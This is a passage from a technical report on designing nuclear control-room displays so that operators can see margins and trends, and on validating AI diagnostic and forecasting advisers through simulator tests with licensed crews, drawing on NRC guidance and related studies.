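The document, also known as NUREG-0700, reached its fourth revision in January 2026. Revision 4 made minor updates to the sections on information displays, user interaction, large panels, on-screen controls and communication. It also added a section on how the parts of a control room should work together to support a crew. This new section brings together the guidance on displays that everyone can see. The listed updates do not include the section on automation, which covers operator support systems and, in the previous edition, drew on technical reports from 1994 and 2015. None of Revision 4's 15 sections is devoted to machine learning or language models.

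Revision 3 of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, from 2020, has several criteria that affect whether operators can see a change in direction:

| Subject | What designers should provide |
|---|---|
| Trends | Graphs that can cover a few minutes or several hours, with curves that operators must compare on the same graph |
| Rates of change | A figure that minor fluctuations do not disturb, and a warning when it does not represent the trend |
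| Calculated values | Access to the rules or calculations behind them |
| Data quality | On safety displays, a mark such as "valid", "invalid" or "unvalidated", with the individual sensor readings available |
| Predictions | Help in projecting the plant's future state where safe operation requires it, and a distinct line style for projected values |
| Support systems | Explanations, and an indication of how certain the system is |

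US regulations require a safety parameter display that can show "data trends on demand" and indicate when the plant is approaching or exceeding a limit. But an operator who has to ask for a trend may not do so until something seems wrong.

The criteria leave designers many choices, such as how to combine ten margins into one score. Experiments and simulator studies can help with some, while others rest on arithmetic or lessons from accidents.

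### Showing margin, rate and time together

A display should show a margin, its rate of change and the period over which the software measured that rate. The NRC says that operators should not have to compute values from displayed data, and gives subcooling margin as an example of a value that a computerised procedure should calculate for them.

The period matters because a rate measured over one minute may be mostly noise, as it is at the start of the worked example. At that point, a display would be wrong to call the margin "stable" but could accurately say "No clear trend in the last minute". A five-minute graph beside that message would soon show the decline.

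The case for having the display calculate the margin is fairly strong. Well-educated adults often fail at similar reasoning, and operators diagnosed faults better with the Rankine display, which drew the margin for them. Those experiments did not test whether showing a rate and its time period helps operators more than a graph alone.

Readings that operators must compare belong on the same time axis, and they are easier to compare in the same unit. A graph of pressure in megapascals and temperature in degrees needs two vertical scales, and changing either scale can make the lines cross or move apart. If the software converts the pressure to a boiling point, both lines are in degrees and the gap between them is the subcooling margin.

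Revision 3 describes another option, a graph of pressure against temperature with a curve that marks where water boils. A short trail of past points shows which way the plant is moving, provided the current point stands out. Neither axis shows time, so operators can judge speed only from the spacing between points.

Experimental support for trend graphs is mixed, since they did not clearly help in the ecological display experiment. The advantage of a common unit is geometric, and crews might still find the graph hard to use under pressure.

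### Combining readings without hiding the worst one

If a display has one overall score, the worst margin should determine it. The NRC warns that averaging curves can "wash out" local variations, and the same happens when software averages the health of ten systems. This argument is arithmetic, so it does not depend on how operators behave.

Designers still have to decide what "worst" means. Suppose the subcooling margin is steady at 50% of normal, while a tank's margin is at 80% of normal and shrinking by 8 percentage points a minute. An index based on the smallest percentage would show subcooling as worst, although the tank will reach its limit in ten minutes. Using the shortest time to a limit instead would identify the tank, but the index would be more sensitive to noise in the rate. A display could show both the smallest margin and the one that will run out first.

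A single bad sensor can also distort a worst-case index, so operators need to see the readings behind it at a glance. Revision 3 allows the individual sensor readings for a safety display to be on a separate page, but notes that people may be less willing to look for information if they have to open other displays to find it. A small row of source readings beside the index would avoid this problem.

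The Rankine display is good evidence for this rule, because one failed measurement made the display very hard to interpret. But the Ohio State experiment with nurses showed that people do not always use the evidence in front of them.

### Marking estimates, old readings and forecasts

An estimate should look different from a measurement. Under Revision 3, designers should also make clear whether an indicator shows the actual state of equipment or only the command sent to it. The misleading relief valve light at Three Mile Island is strong evidence for marking this second difference.

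Software should mark a calculated value with the age of its oldest input and the quality of its worst one. If the pressure reading at minute 10 of the worked example were 90 seconds old, the calculated subcooling margin would be about 17 °C instead of 11 °C. If the display showed only the time of the calculation, operators could not tell from it that the pressure reading was old.

A predicted time needs a range and a note of whether it assumes operators will act. The dashed line in Revision 3 distinguishes a forecast from a measurement but does not show how wrong the forecast might be. Developers also need to check how often the true value falls inside the range, because Lee and colleagues found that a range can be too narrow. The forecasting studies did not test whether operators make better decisions with a range, so the support for this rule is statistical.

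### "Trust, but verify"

Idaho National Laboratory has tried putting supporting evidence beside machine-learned diagnoses, though for maintenance staff rather than control room crews. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call the approach "trust, but verify" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, and base it on the observation that nuclear plant staff do not rely on a single source of data to make a decision. With the utility PSEG, they built a display with several levels of detail for a plant's circulating water system.

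Walker and colleagues then surveyed people at a 2023 conference on nuclear instrumentation. The responses suggested that people would be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, if the display gave them enough information to trust the recommendation. Designers may therefore do better to show evidence about the equipment than to explain how the algorithm works. However, people can feel comfortable with a wrong recommendation, and the researchers left a comparison of decisions with and without the software's advice to a future study.

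Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a later version, called VIPER, in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*. They asked staff at a PSEG event what amount and variety of information they would need before trusting its recommendations, and built several of the findings into the software. VIPER shows past data and forecasts, and lets users compare several signals on one graph. It also links trends to the operations log, which can help users distinguish a planned pump shutdown from a fault.

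VIPER can run several diagnostic models and combine their results by voting. Hard voting gives each model one vote, while soft voting averages the models' probabilities. If three models gave fault probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5%, hard voting would report a fault by two votes to one, but soft voting would produce an average of 38% and report no fault. An operator who saw only the result would not know that the models' estimates differed widely or that the other voting method would have given the opposite answer.

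A display should show rival diagnoses together, with a reading that would help tell them apart. In Idaho's letdown test, for example, PRO-AID could not distinguish the leak from a blockage. However, there is little evidence that listing rival diagnoses would make crews more accurate. Models trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement can mislead.

The display should also warn operators when conditions are outside the range on which developers tested the software. Walker and colleagues examined how prediction errors relate to the distance between a new set of readings and the nearest example in the training data. One measure they used, the Chebyshev distance, is the largest difference in any single reading once all readings are on a common scale.

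Measuring the distance between current readings and the training examples can reveal a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the training data contain two examples, one with pressure and level both at +2 on the common scale and one with both at −2. If the level is now +2 and the pressure −2, each value is familiar, but the combination is a distance of 4 from either example. The Three Mile Island crew faced a similar combination of high level and low pressure.

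Such a warning is useful, but its absence does not prove that the software is reliable. One of the accident classifiers that could answer "unknown" failed to do so for most examples of an unfamiliar accident. When there is no warning, "No unfamiliar conditions detected" would be a more accurate message than "diagnosis reliable".

### Seeing into the automation and through it

Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish two kinds of transparency. One shows operators how the automation works, including the software's goal, its inputs and what it is doing. The other lets operators see through the automation to follow the plant itself, even while automatic controls are changing it.

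Suppose a leaking spray valve is slowly cooling the steam in a pressurizer, and the heaters are holding the pressure steady. A display of the automation's workings might show that the pressure controller is in automatic mode and using 80% of the available heater power. To make the process visible, the display would also need to show that heater power has risen from 20% to 80% in half an hour. At that rate, the pressure graph will stay flat for another ten minutes, until the heaters reach full power, and then start to fall.

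Skraaning includes both kinds of problem in a list of automation failures. Designers may hide the automation's goals and inner workings from operators, and active automatic systems may mask a component's failure. Skraaning also cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. Explaining only the automation's logic might have made its commands look reasonable, because they followed from the false input.

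The available experiments give somewhat more support to showing the plant process than to explaining the AI. Ecological displays, which show the process, helped licensed operators with unanticipated events. In the medical experiment with a biased AI system, explanations barely reduced the harm to clinicians' accuracy. But the two experiments involved different people and tasks, so they do not show that one kind of transparency is always better. Operators also need some information about the automation to know whether it will keep correcting a disturbance or is about to run out of capacity.

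### When the rules conflict

Every extra piece of evidence takes time to read. The Idaho crews warned about too many graphs, and the NRC recommends that displays made up mostly of text and numbers fill no more than a quarter of the screen. Its rule of thumb for normal conditions is to highlight at most 10% of the information, because highlighting stops working when it is overused.

Designers can put the margin and time first and leave the detailed calculations on another page, but anything that could overturn the main message should stay beside it. If two diagnoses are almost equally likely, for instance, operators should see both without having to press a button.

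Reducing false alerts from early-warning software can leave the crew less time to act. Suppose a plant has two slow faults a year and its software detects both, but also raises one false alert a week. Only about one alert in 27 would be real. If the software waited for five minutes of consistent evidence, and this reduced false alerts to four a year, one alert in three would be real. For a leak like the one in Idaho's letdown test, which took 26 minutes to reach the alarm setpoints, the crew would still be warned about 20 minutes before the alarms. For a fault that reaches a limit in six minutes, they would have only one minute left.

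The software could therefore warn sooner when the estimated time margin is short and wait longer when it is long. It could also show weak evidence as a subtle change on the screen and save sounds for stronger evidence. The false alert rates in the example are hypothetical, and a real plant would have to measure its own.

Some operators want a clear recommendation, especially when they have little time. A recommendation is easiest to justify when the same action would be right under every plausible diagnosis. COSS's advice to isolate the letdown line, for example, did not depend on the leak's exact location. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, injecting less water would have been sensible if the system had been too full, but it was dangerous during a leak. When plausible diagnoses call for different actions, the software should first direct operators to a reading that could show which diagnosis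 is right.

The crew should also be free to disagree with a recommendation. Revision 3 says that users of computerised procedures should be able to check the system's assessment and override any of its evaluations. It also calls for training so that operators are not reluctant to go against the system.

### Redesigning a misleading summary

In the worked example of falling pressure and temperature, a panel at minute 10 might show a health index, a warning light, a short description and a diagnosis. The index, light and description would all be accurate, but the crew could still not realise that the coolant was about five minutes from boiling.

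| Part of the panel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | Plant health 96%, amber light | Subcooling margin 11 °C, shrinking faster |
| Time left | Not shown | Boiling in about 4 to 7 minutes if nobody acts |
| Direction | Pressure and temperature are falling gradually | Margin was 17 °C five minutes ago and is now shrinking by 1.5 °C a minute |
| Graph | None | Coolant temperature and boiling point over the last ten minutes |
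| Possible causes | Coolant leak | Coolant leak or steam leak; check steam generator pressure |
| Data quality | Not shown | Pressure sensors agree; oldest reading is one second old |
| Tested range | Not shown | No unfamiliar conditions detected |

The range of times comes from uncertainty in the two rates. Suppose the pressure could be falling by 0.50 to 0.60 MPa a minute and the temperature by 2.3 to 2.7 °C a minute. The coolant would boil soonest, in 4.2 minutes, if the pressure were falling at its fastest and the temperature at its slowest, and latest, in 6.9 minutes, with the opposite combination. An operator who sees two downward arrows might not expect that a slower fall in temperature leaves less time before boiling.

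The new panel takes longer to read in full, so its figures for the margin and the time left should be large enough for the crew to see first. The crew can then check both on the graph. The two possible causes are examples, and a real system would need evidence for each before listing it.

The panel's rate estimate also has to account for the crew's actions. If an operator stops the fall in both readings at minute 11, a rate calculated at minute 12 from the previous five minutes would still include four minutes of old data. The panel would show the margin still shrinking after it had steadied, and the operator might conclude that the action had failed. The software should mark the action on the graph, start a new estimate from that point and show "recalculating" until it has enough data.

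## Validating the tool together with its operators

The redesigned panel in the worked example gives a crew more information than a health score and an amber light, but only a test with crews could show whether they would see boiling coming sooner. Developers usually test their software on stored data and count how often it is right. This count leaves out the crew, who may ignore a correct warning or believe a wrong one.

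### Why accuracy on stored data is not enough

The chance that a crew with a support system misses an approaching limit is

(share of cases where the tool is right × chance that the crew misses the limit when it is right) + (share where it is wrong × chance that the crew misses the limit when it is wrong)

Stored data can show how often a tool is right, but not how often crews miss a limit when it is right or wrong. In a hypothetical comparison of two tools, crews miss the limit in 2% of the cases where either tool is right. The first tool is right 98% of the time, but it is so persuasive that crews miss the limit in 90% of the cases where it is wrong. The second is right 95% of the time but shows its evidence, and crews miss the limit in 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Overall, crews would miss the limit in 3.8% of cases with the more accurate tool and 2.9% with the less accurate one.

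A mock regulatory review of PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic program, led to a similar warning. Argonne prepared an application to use the program on a sodium purification system, and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. In *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) describe the review and advise that the "most performant AI model might not be the safest AI-powered system". On their four-level scale for judging such applications, a tool can reach the third level for performance through tests on its specific task, but the top level requires tests with its end users. They left for future work how to use a tool's effect on safety to determine how accurate it needs to be.

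Stored data also doesn't change with what the tool displays or what operators do. In a recorded run, the pressure keeps falling whatever the tool displays, so a tool could be right about every recorded run and still be wrong about a plant whose crew has begun taking corrective action.

### Integrated system validation

The nuclear industry tests people and equipment together through integrated system validation. In a keynote paper published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), John O'Hara of Brookhaven defines it as the use of performance-based tests to determine whether hardware, software and personnel together meet performance requirements and support safe operation. The NRC has had a method and review criteria for it since *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997). Performance-based tests measure what the crew and plant achieve, so a panel could meet every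 display guideline and still fail if crews using it let the coolant boil.

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, known as NUREG-0711 (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), divides a human factors programme into twelve elements. These include task analysis, staffing, display design, procedures and training, followed by verification and validation, and finally monitoring of human performance in the working plant. Verification checks the design against its requirements, while validation tests it in use. Because full validation comes late, when changes are expensive, designers also need smaller, earlier tests with operators.

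The NRC developed NUREG-0711 for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many new designs are smaller, use other coolants or depend less on operators. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), interim guidance issued in March, therefore gives reviewers five steps for fitting a review to an application under Part 53:

1. Describe the plant, how people will operate it and which human actions matter to safety.
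2. Choose the aspects of the design that may need review.
3. Choose which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine.
4. Select the standards to apply.
5. Assemble these into a plan and a schedule.

In the second step, reviewers consider risk, safety significance and uncertainty, including uncertainty from limited operating experience. An AI adviser in a control room would qualify on limited operating experience alone. However, applicants do not have to carry out the particular activities in NUREG-0711. Plans for reviewing an operating licence should normally cover three subjects: the division of work between people and automation, the staffing plan, and the applicant's method for identifying important human actions. Validation with crews is not one of them. An applicant who showed that a plant needed no human action for safety might therefore get only a light review of the plant's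 advisory displays.

### How existing guidance treats AI

In June 2023, the NRC began to assess whether its rules and guidance could accommodate AI. (Its website now uses "super intelligence" for the same technologies, following an executive order in September 2026, according to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026).) The Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment, which covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Nuclear Engineering International explains each category, and three of them bear directly on operator support:

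- Some guides imply that a person will perform an action or task that AI could now do.
- Guides to testing before a plant starts up list the systems to test but may omit AI. Tests of AI in safety systems would need to cover software malfunctions and whether the system fails safely.
- Guides on training and human factors leave open how operators' training should change, and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control back to operators.

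An AI adviser fits awkwardly into the category of implied manual actions because a person still acts. If a guide expects an operator to confirm that pressure is stable, an operator who reads "pressure stable" in a generated summary has arguably done so, although whoever wrote the guide probably meant the operator to check a gauge.

The NRC concluded that its framework is generally sufficient for AI but needs clarification in some areas. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledges that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. The assessment recommended guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. The NRC working group that considered these recommendations preferred new guidance documents to new regulations.

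Older research supports testing how crews cope when the tool or its inputs fail. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) examines how partial failures of digital systems affect operators, using experiments, plant experience and failure records. The report, NUREG/CR-7264, began as a 2010 draft, and the NRC published it to preserve the reasoning and method behind guidance already in use.

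In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project, regulators, plant operators and developers invented a tool that looks for anomalies in live plant data, wrote a mock safety case for it and examined the case in two workshops. The participants decided that explainability alone is not enough where the safety consequences are high, and called for standards for validating AI, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They also suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models, and preventing the tool from operating outside the conditions in its training data, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

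RegLab participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. A wrong forecast would then be more serious, because the plant would have less margin left when the crew discovered the mistake. The exercise relied on discussion and did not test crews. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) also covers human factors, risk assessment and monitoring after deployment.

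These texts differ in authority. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes note that in the United States, only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders contain legally binding requirements.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, for plants licensed under it | Binding, including its rules on human factors design, safety displays and staffing |
| NUREG-0711 and the March 2026 interim guidance | Guidance for NRC reviewers |
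| NUREG/CR-7264 and the AI gap analysis | Research for the NRC |
| RegLab report | Conclusions of a voluntary international exercise |
| IAEA report | Expert opinion, without a consensus of member states |

### A test with and without the tool

To validate a tool that diagnoses faults and forecasts when the plant will reach a limit, a utility could, for example, recruit 16 licensed crews from several plants, with a realistic mix of experience. Each crew would work in a full-scope simulator both with and without the tool.

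Each scenario would need two versions, with similar physics but different equipment, so that no crew solves the same problem twice. Half the crews would use the tool in one version and half in the other, and half would start with the tool and half without. Differences between crews and improvement with practice would then affect both conditions about equally.

Crews without the tool should still have a calculated margin and a trend graph. Otherwise the test might show only that extra information helps, which was a weakness of the comparisons with the Rankine and DURESS displays.

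| Scenario | What happens in the plant | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging readings | Pressure falls while pressurizer level rises | Correctly warns of a leak |
| Drifting sensor | Pressure falls by 0.1 MPa a minute, but one sensor drifts upward at the same rate | Uses that sensor and reports steady pressure |
| New fault | Equipment fails in a way absent from the training data | Names the most similar fault it knows |
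| Confident error | A leak will bring the plant to a limit in 12 minutes | Reports a blockage with 97% confidence and 40 minutes left |
| No fault | Readings move during a planned power reduction | Raises a false alert |
| Lost tool | A slow leak develops | Warns correctly, then goes blank after ten minutes |

People outside the development team should choose the new fault and keep it secret from the developers, who could otherwise add it to the training data. Lau and colleagues' Halden study of unanticipated events is a precedent for such scenarios. The confident but wrong diagnosis should fit most of the readings, because operators would too easily reject an absurd one.

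Crews also need enough practice to develop ordinary habits with the tool. Stein warns that an aid with 95% accuracy may cause its most serious failures after people have learned that they usually don't need to check it. A crew that first used the tool that morning would probably be more suspicious of it than one that had used it for a year. Several days of practice with mostly correct advice would reduce this difference but not remove it.

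### What to measure

At unpredictable moments, the researchers would pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask each operator whether the margin was growing, steady or shrinking, and how many minutes were left before the limit if nobody acted. They could check the answers by running a copy of the simulation forward from the same moment without any further action.

A suitable score for the second answer is

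error = ln(estimated time ÷ true time)

At minute 10 of the worked example, the coolant is 5.3 minutes from boiling. An operator who drew a straight line through the earlier margins would answer about 12 minutes and score +0.82, while one who answered 3 minutes would score −0.57. A positive score means that the operator expects more time than there is, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. Because the score is logarithmic, an estimate of twice the true time counts as much as an estimate of half. When no limit is approaching, only the question about direction has a usable answer.

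Pauses may prompt operators to think about trends they would otherwise have ignored, so some runs should have none. In those runs, the researchers would time how long each crew took to mention the problem or act on it. They must also count the crews that never noticed. If four crews detect a fault after 4, 5, 6 and 8 minutes and a fifth never does, the average for the four is 5.75 minutes, which leaves out the crew that missed it. The median for all five is 6 minutes, and the researchers should report the miss beside it.

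Screen logs and eye tracking can show whether anyone looked at the readings that contradicted the tool's advice before the crew followed it. Researchers should also ask the operators what those readings were, because the Halden pilot showed that looking is not enough.

After the tool goes blank, evaluators would measure how long the crew takes to once again judge correctly where the plant is heading and reasonably estimate the time left before it reaches the limit. They would compare the result with that of crews that never had the tool. If those crews do better, the tool may have kept the others from following the plant themselves. Researchers at Halden have begun to study similar problems. The draft programme in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2026) lists a simulator study of how operators perform after losing an overview display, and a Korean proposal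 to reduce overreliance on AI support through "deliberate cognitive friction".

The utility should set the pass criteria before the test and apply them to each scenario separately. A tool that saved crews five minutes in each of nine scenarios but delayed them by 20 minutes in a tenth would save two and a half minutes on average, yet the plant might reach the limit in the tenth. Crews with the tool should judge the plant's approach to the limit better than crews without it when the tool is right, and no worse, within a small tolerance fixed in advance, when it is wrong. The utility should also count unnecessary trips, because otherwise a tool that led crews to shut down a healthy plant could pass.

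### What a small test can prove

If crews have a true miss rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

| Independent runs without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
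| 6 | 39% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

After 30 perfect runs, the true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. A single miss in 30 would raise that upper limit to about 15%. If the 30 perfect runs were split evenly among five kinds of scenario, each kind would have only six runs and an upper limit of 39%. In the proposed test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17% even if all 16 crews caught the confident error.

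Repeated runs by one crew provide less information than the same number of runs by different crews, because a crew that checks carefully in one run will probably do so in the next. A common approximation for the number of independent runs is

effective number = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per crew and *ρ* is the correlation between runs by the same crew. If six crews each complete five runs and *ρ* is 0.5, the 30 runs are worth about ten, and a perfect result would allow a miss rate of 26%. If every crew always behaved the same way, the 30 runs would be worth only six. Different crews from one plant are not fully independent either, since they share instructors and procedures.

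Comparing how often crews miss limits with and without the tool also takes more runs than a simulator programme can easily provide. If crews missed 30% of limits without the tool and 10% with it, a test would need about 62 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Time estimates are more informative because every run yields a number, not just a hit or a miss. If the tool typically reduced crews' overestimates of the remaining time by a factor of 1.5, and the difference between each crew's two scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 14 crews would be enough. The proposed 16 crews could therefore show whether the tool improves judgement of where the plant is heading, but not that disastrous mistakes are rare.

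### Can safety rest on the conventional systems?

Bye contrasts the 94% of correct answers that AI engineers might consider good with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. The 94% is illustrative, and Bye does not specify whether the failure rate is per hour, per year or per use. The gap is still enormous, since 94% means one wrong answer in about 17. No crew test could show that a tool meets the required rate, because that would take about three million runs without a failure, or more than 800 years at ten runs a day.

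Bye gets around the problem by not making the AI responsible for safety. Engineers can restrict an AI controller's inputs and outputs, test it for its intended use and put a conventional protection system in parallel with it. If the controller drives a tank's level too low, the protection system trips the plant. The safety claim then rests on the protection system, which engineers already know how to analyse. This works well for an AI controller as long as the protection system does not depend on the same sensors or software.

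An adviser that misleads people is harder to contain, because operators can interfere with the conventional systems, as one did at Three Mile Island by cutting emergency injection. An adviser that agreed with that decision could have helped to stop the pumps without being connected to them.

Suppose automatic injection fails in one of every 10,000 events that need it. Suppose also that an AI adviser gives wrong advice in 6% of those events, and that the crew follows it and stops the injection in a tenth of those cases. The crew would then stop a working system in 0.6% of events, 60 times as often as the equipment fails. This would fall to the equipment's failure rate only if crews followed the wrong advice no more than once in 600 cases. Demonstrating that would take about 1,800 independent runs with wrong advice, even if no crew followed it.

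For some slow faults, no automatic system backs up the crew's judgement. If an adviser takes up the time the crew needs for diagnosis, the conventional systems may act only after equipment is damaged. An adviser could also cause more trips, and the safety systems must work each time.

Conventional rules can protect against some bad advice. A plant could forbid anyone to reduce injection unless an instrument independent of the adviser shows an adequate subcooling margin. RegLab participants suggested fixed rules and physics models, which could block impossible advice before the crew sees it. Neither safeguard would stop a believable misdiagnosis that broke no rule, such as calling a leak a blockage.

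Bye wants the same requirements for the whole system whatever technology it contains, and he wants people and AI tested together before use. He argues that a parallel conventional safety system can limit the harm from some AI errors, but he does not claim that it makes an AI adviser harmless, so it does not replace validation with crews. Stein, discussing AI-assisted safety reviews, asks a question that such tests should answer: "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

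### After installation

A validation test lasts days or weeks, while a plant may use the tool for years. The last element of NUREG-0711, human performance monitoring, covers those years of use. To monitor an advisory tool, the plant would need to record each alert, what the crew checked, whether they followed the advice and what engineers later found. If crews accepted a growing share of alerts without any check, that would be a warning sign even if every alert had been right.

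Ordinary operation provides limited evidence for validation because serious faults are rare and crews act on the tool's advice. If the tool predicts a trip in 20 minutes and the crew prevents it, nobody learns whether the 20-minute estimate was right. Plants could gather some of the missing evidence by including wrong advice in refresher training.

Periodic testing was the largest category in the NRC's gap analysis. Many guides assume that people do the testing and monitoring, so a plant that gave this work to AI would also need a way to check the AI.

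The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators have noted that AI "could also be dynamically retrained" to benefit from new information, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. Retraining also changes the tool that the crews tested. Suppose the old version was wrong in 60 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one is wrong in 30, including 20 that the old version got right. Accuracy has risen from 94% to 97%, but the new version makes 20 errors in situations where crews have learned to trust the tool.

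A plant could base the amount of retesting on what had changed in the tool. After every update, engineers would replay the stored cases and examine each one where the diagnosis, forecast or wording had changed. If the new version made different kinds of error, used more confident wording or gave warnings at a different time, crews would need to repeat the relevant simulator scenarios. Until then, the plant should keep using the tested version. A utility that relied on another company's language model would need that company to agree not to change it without notice.

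Recalibration needs the same care, even when the software stays the same. In the mock review of PRO-AID, reviewers asked how a plant would decide that the program needed recalibrating. Pumps wear and heat exchangers collect deposits, so equations fitted to old data gradually stop matching healthy equipment and start to produce false alerts. But if engineers refit the equations every month while a small leak is slowly growing, the program may start treating the leak as normal. They would need evidence, other than the program's own diagnosis, that the equipment was healthy before using the latest readings as the new baseline.
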